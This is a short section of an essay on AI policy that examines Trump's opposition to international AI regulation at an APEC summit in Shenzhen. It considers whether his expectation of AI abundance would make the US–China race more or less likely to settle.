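### A president who expects abundance

Trump has mostly refused to slow AI down. In Shenzhen he told other leaders that the US opposed "anything to control or stifle" it, according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Earlier in November he said in a television interview that he didn't "mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America in "a deep second position". He argued that China would build the technology if the US did not, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

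Trump also said, wrongly, that China has no guardrails. Since 2023 China has required developers of some public AI services to pass a security assessment. But those rules mostly govern what content the services may give users, so they are little evidence that China would slow its most advanced research.

Trump expects abundance, so he seems to meet Drexler's condition that actors foresee the expansion. In Shenzhen he called AI "the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution" and "almost completely good". But he has also maintained that whoever wins the AI race wins in general, and for someone who believes that, larger total gains are a reason to compete harder. The prospect of abundance would make him more willing to settle only if he also believed that second place was safe and that the gap would not keep growing.

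Trump's objection to a deep second place applies mainly to limits that bind only the US. A limit that China also kept to would not put the US behind, so by his own reasoning it should be easier to accept. But it would require the kind of international rule that he told the leaders in Shenzhen he would not allow.
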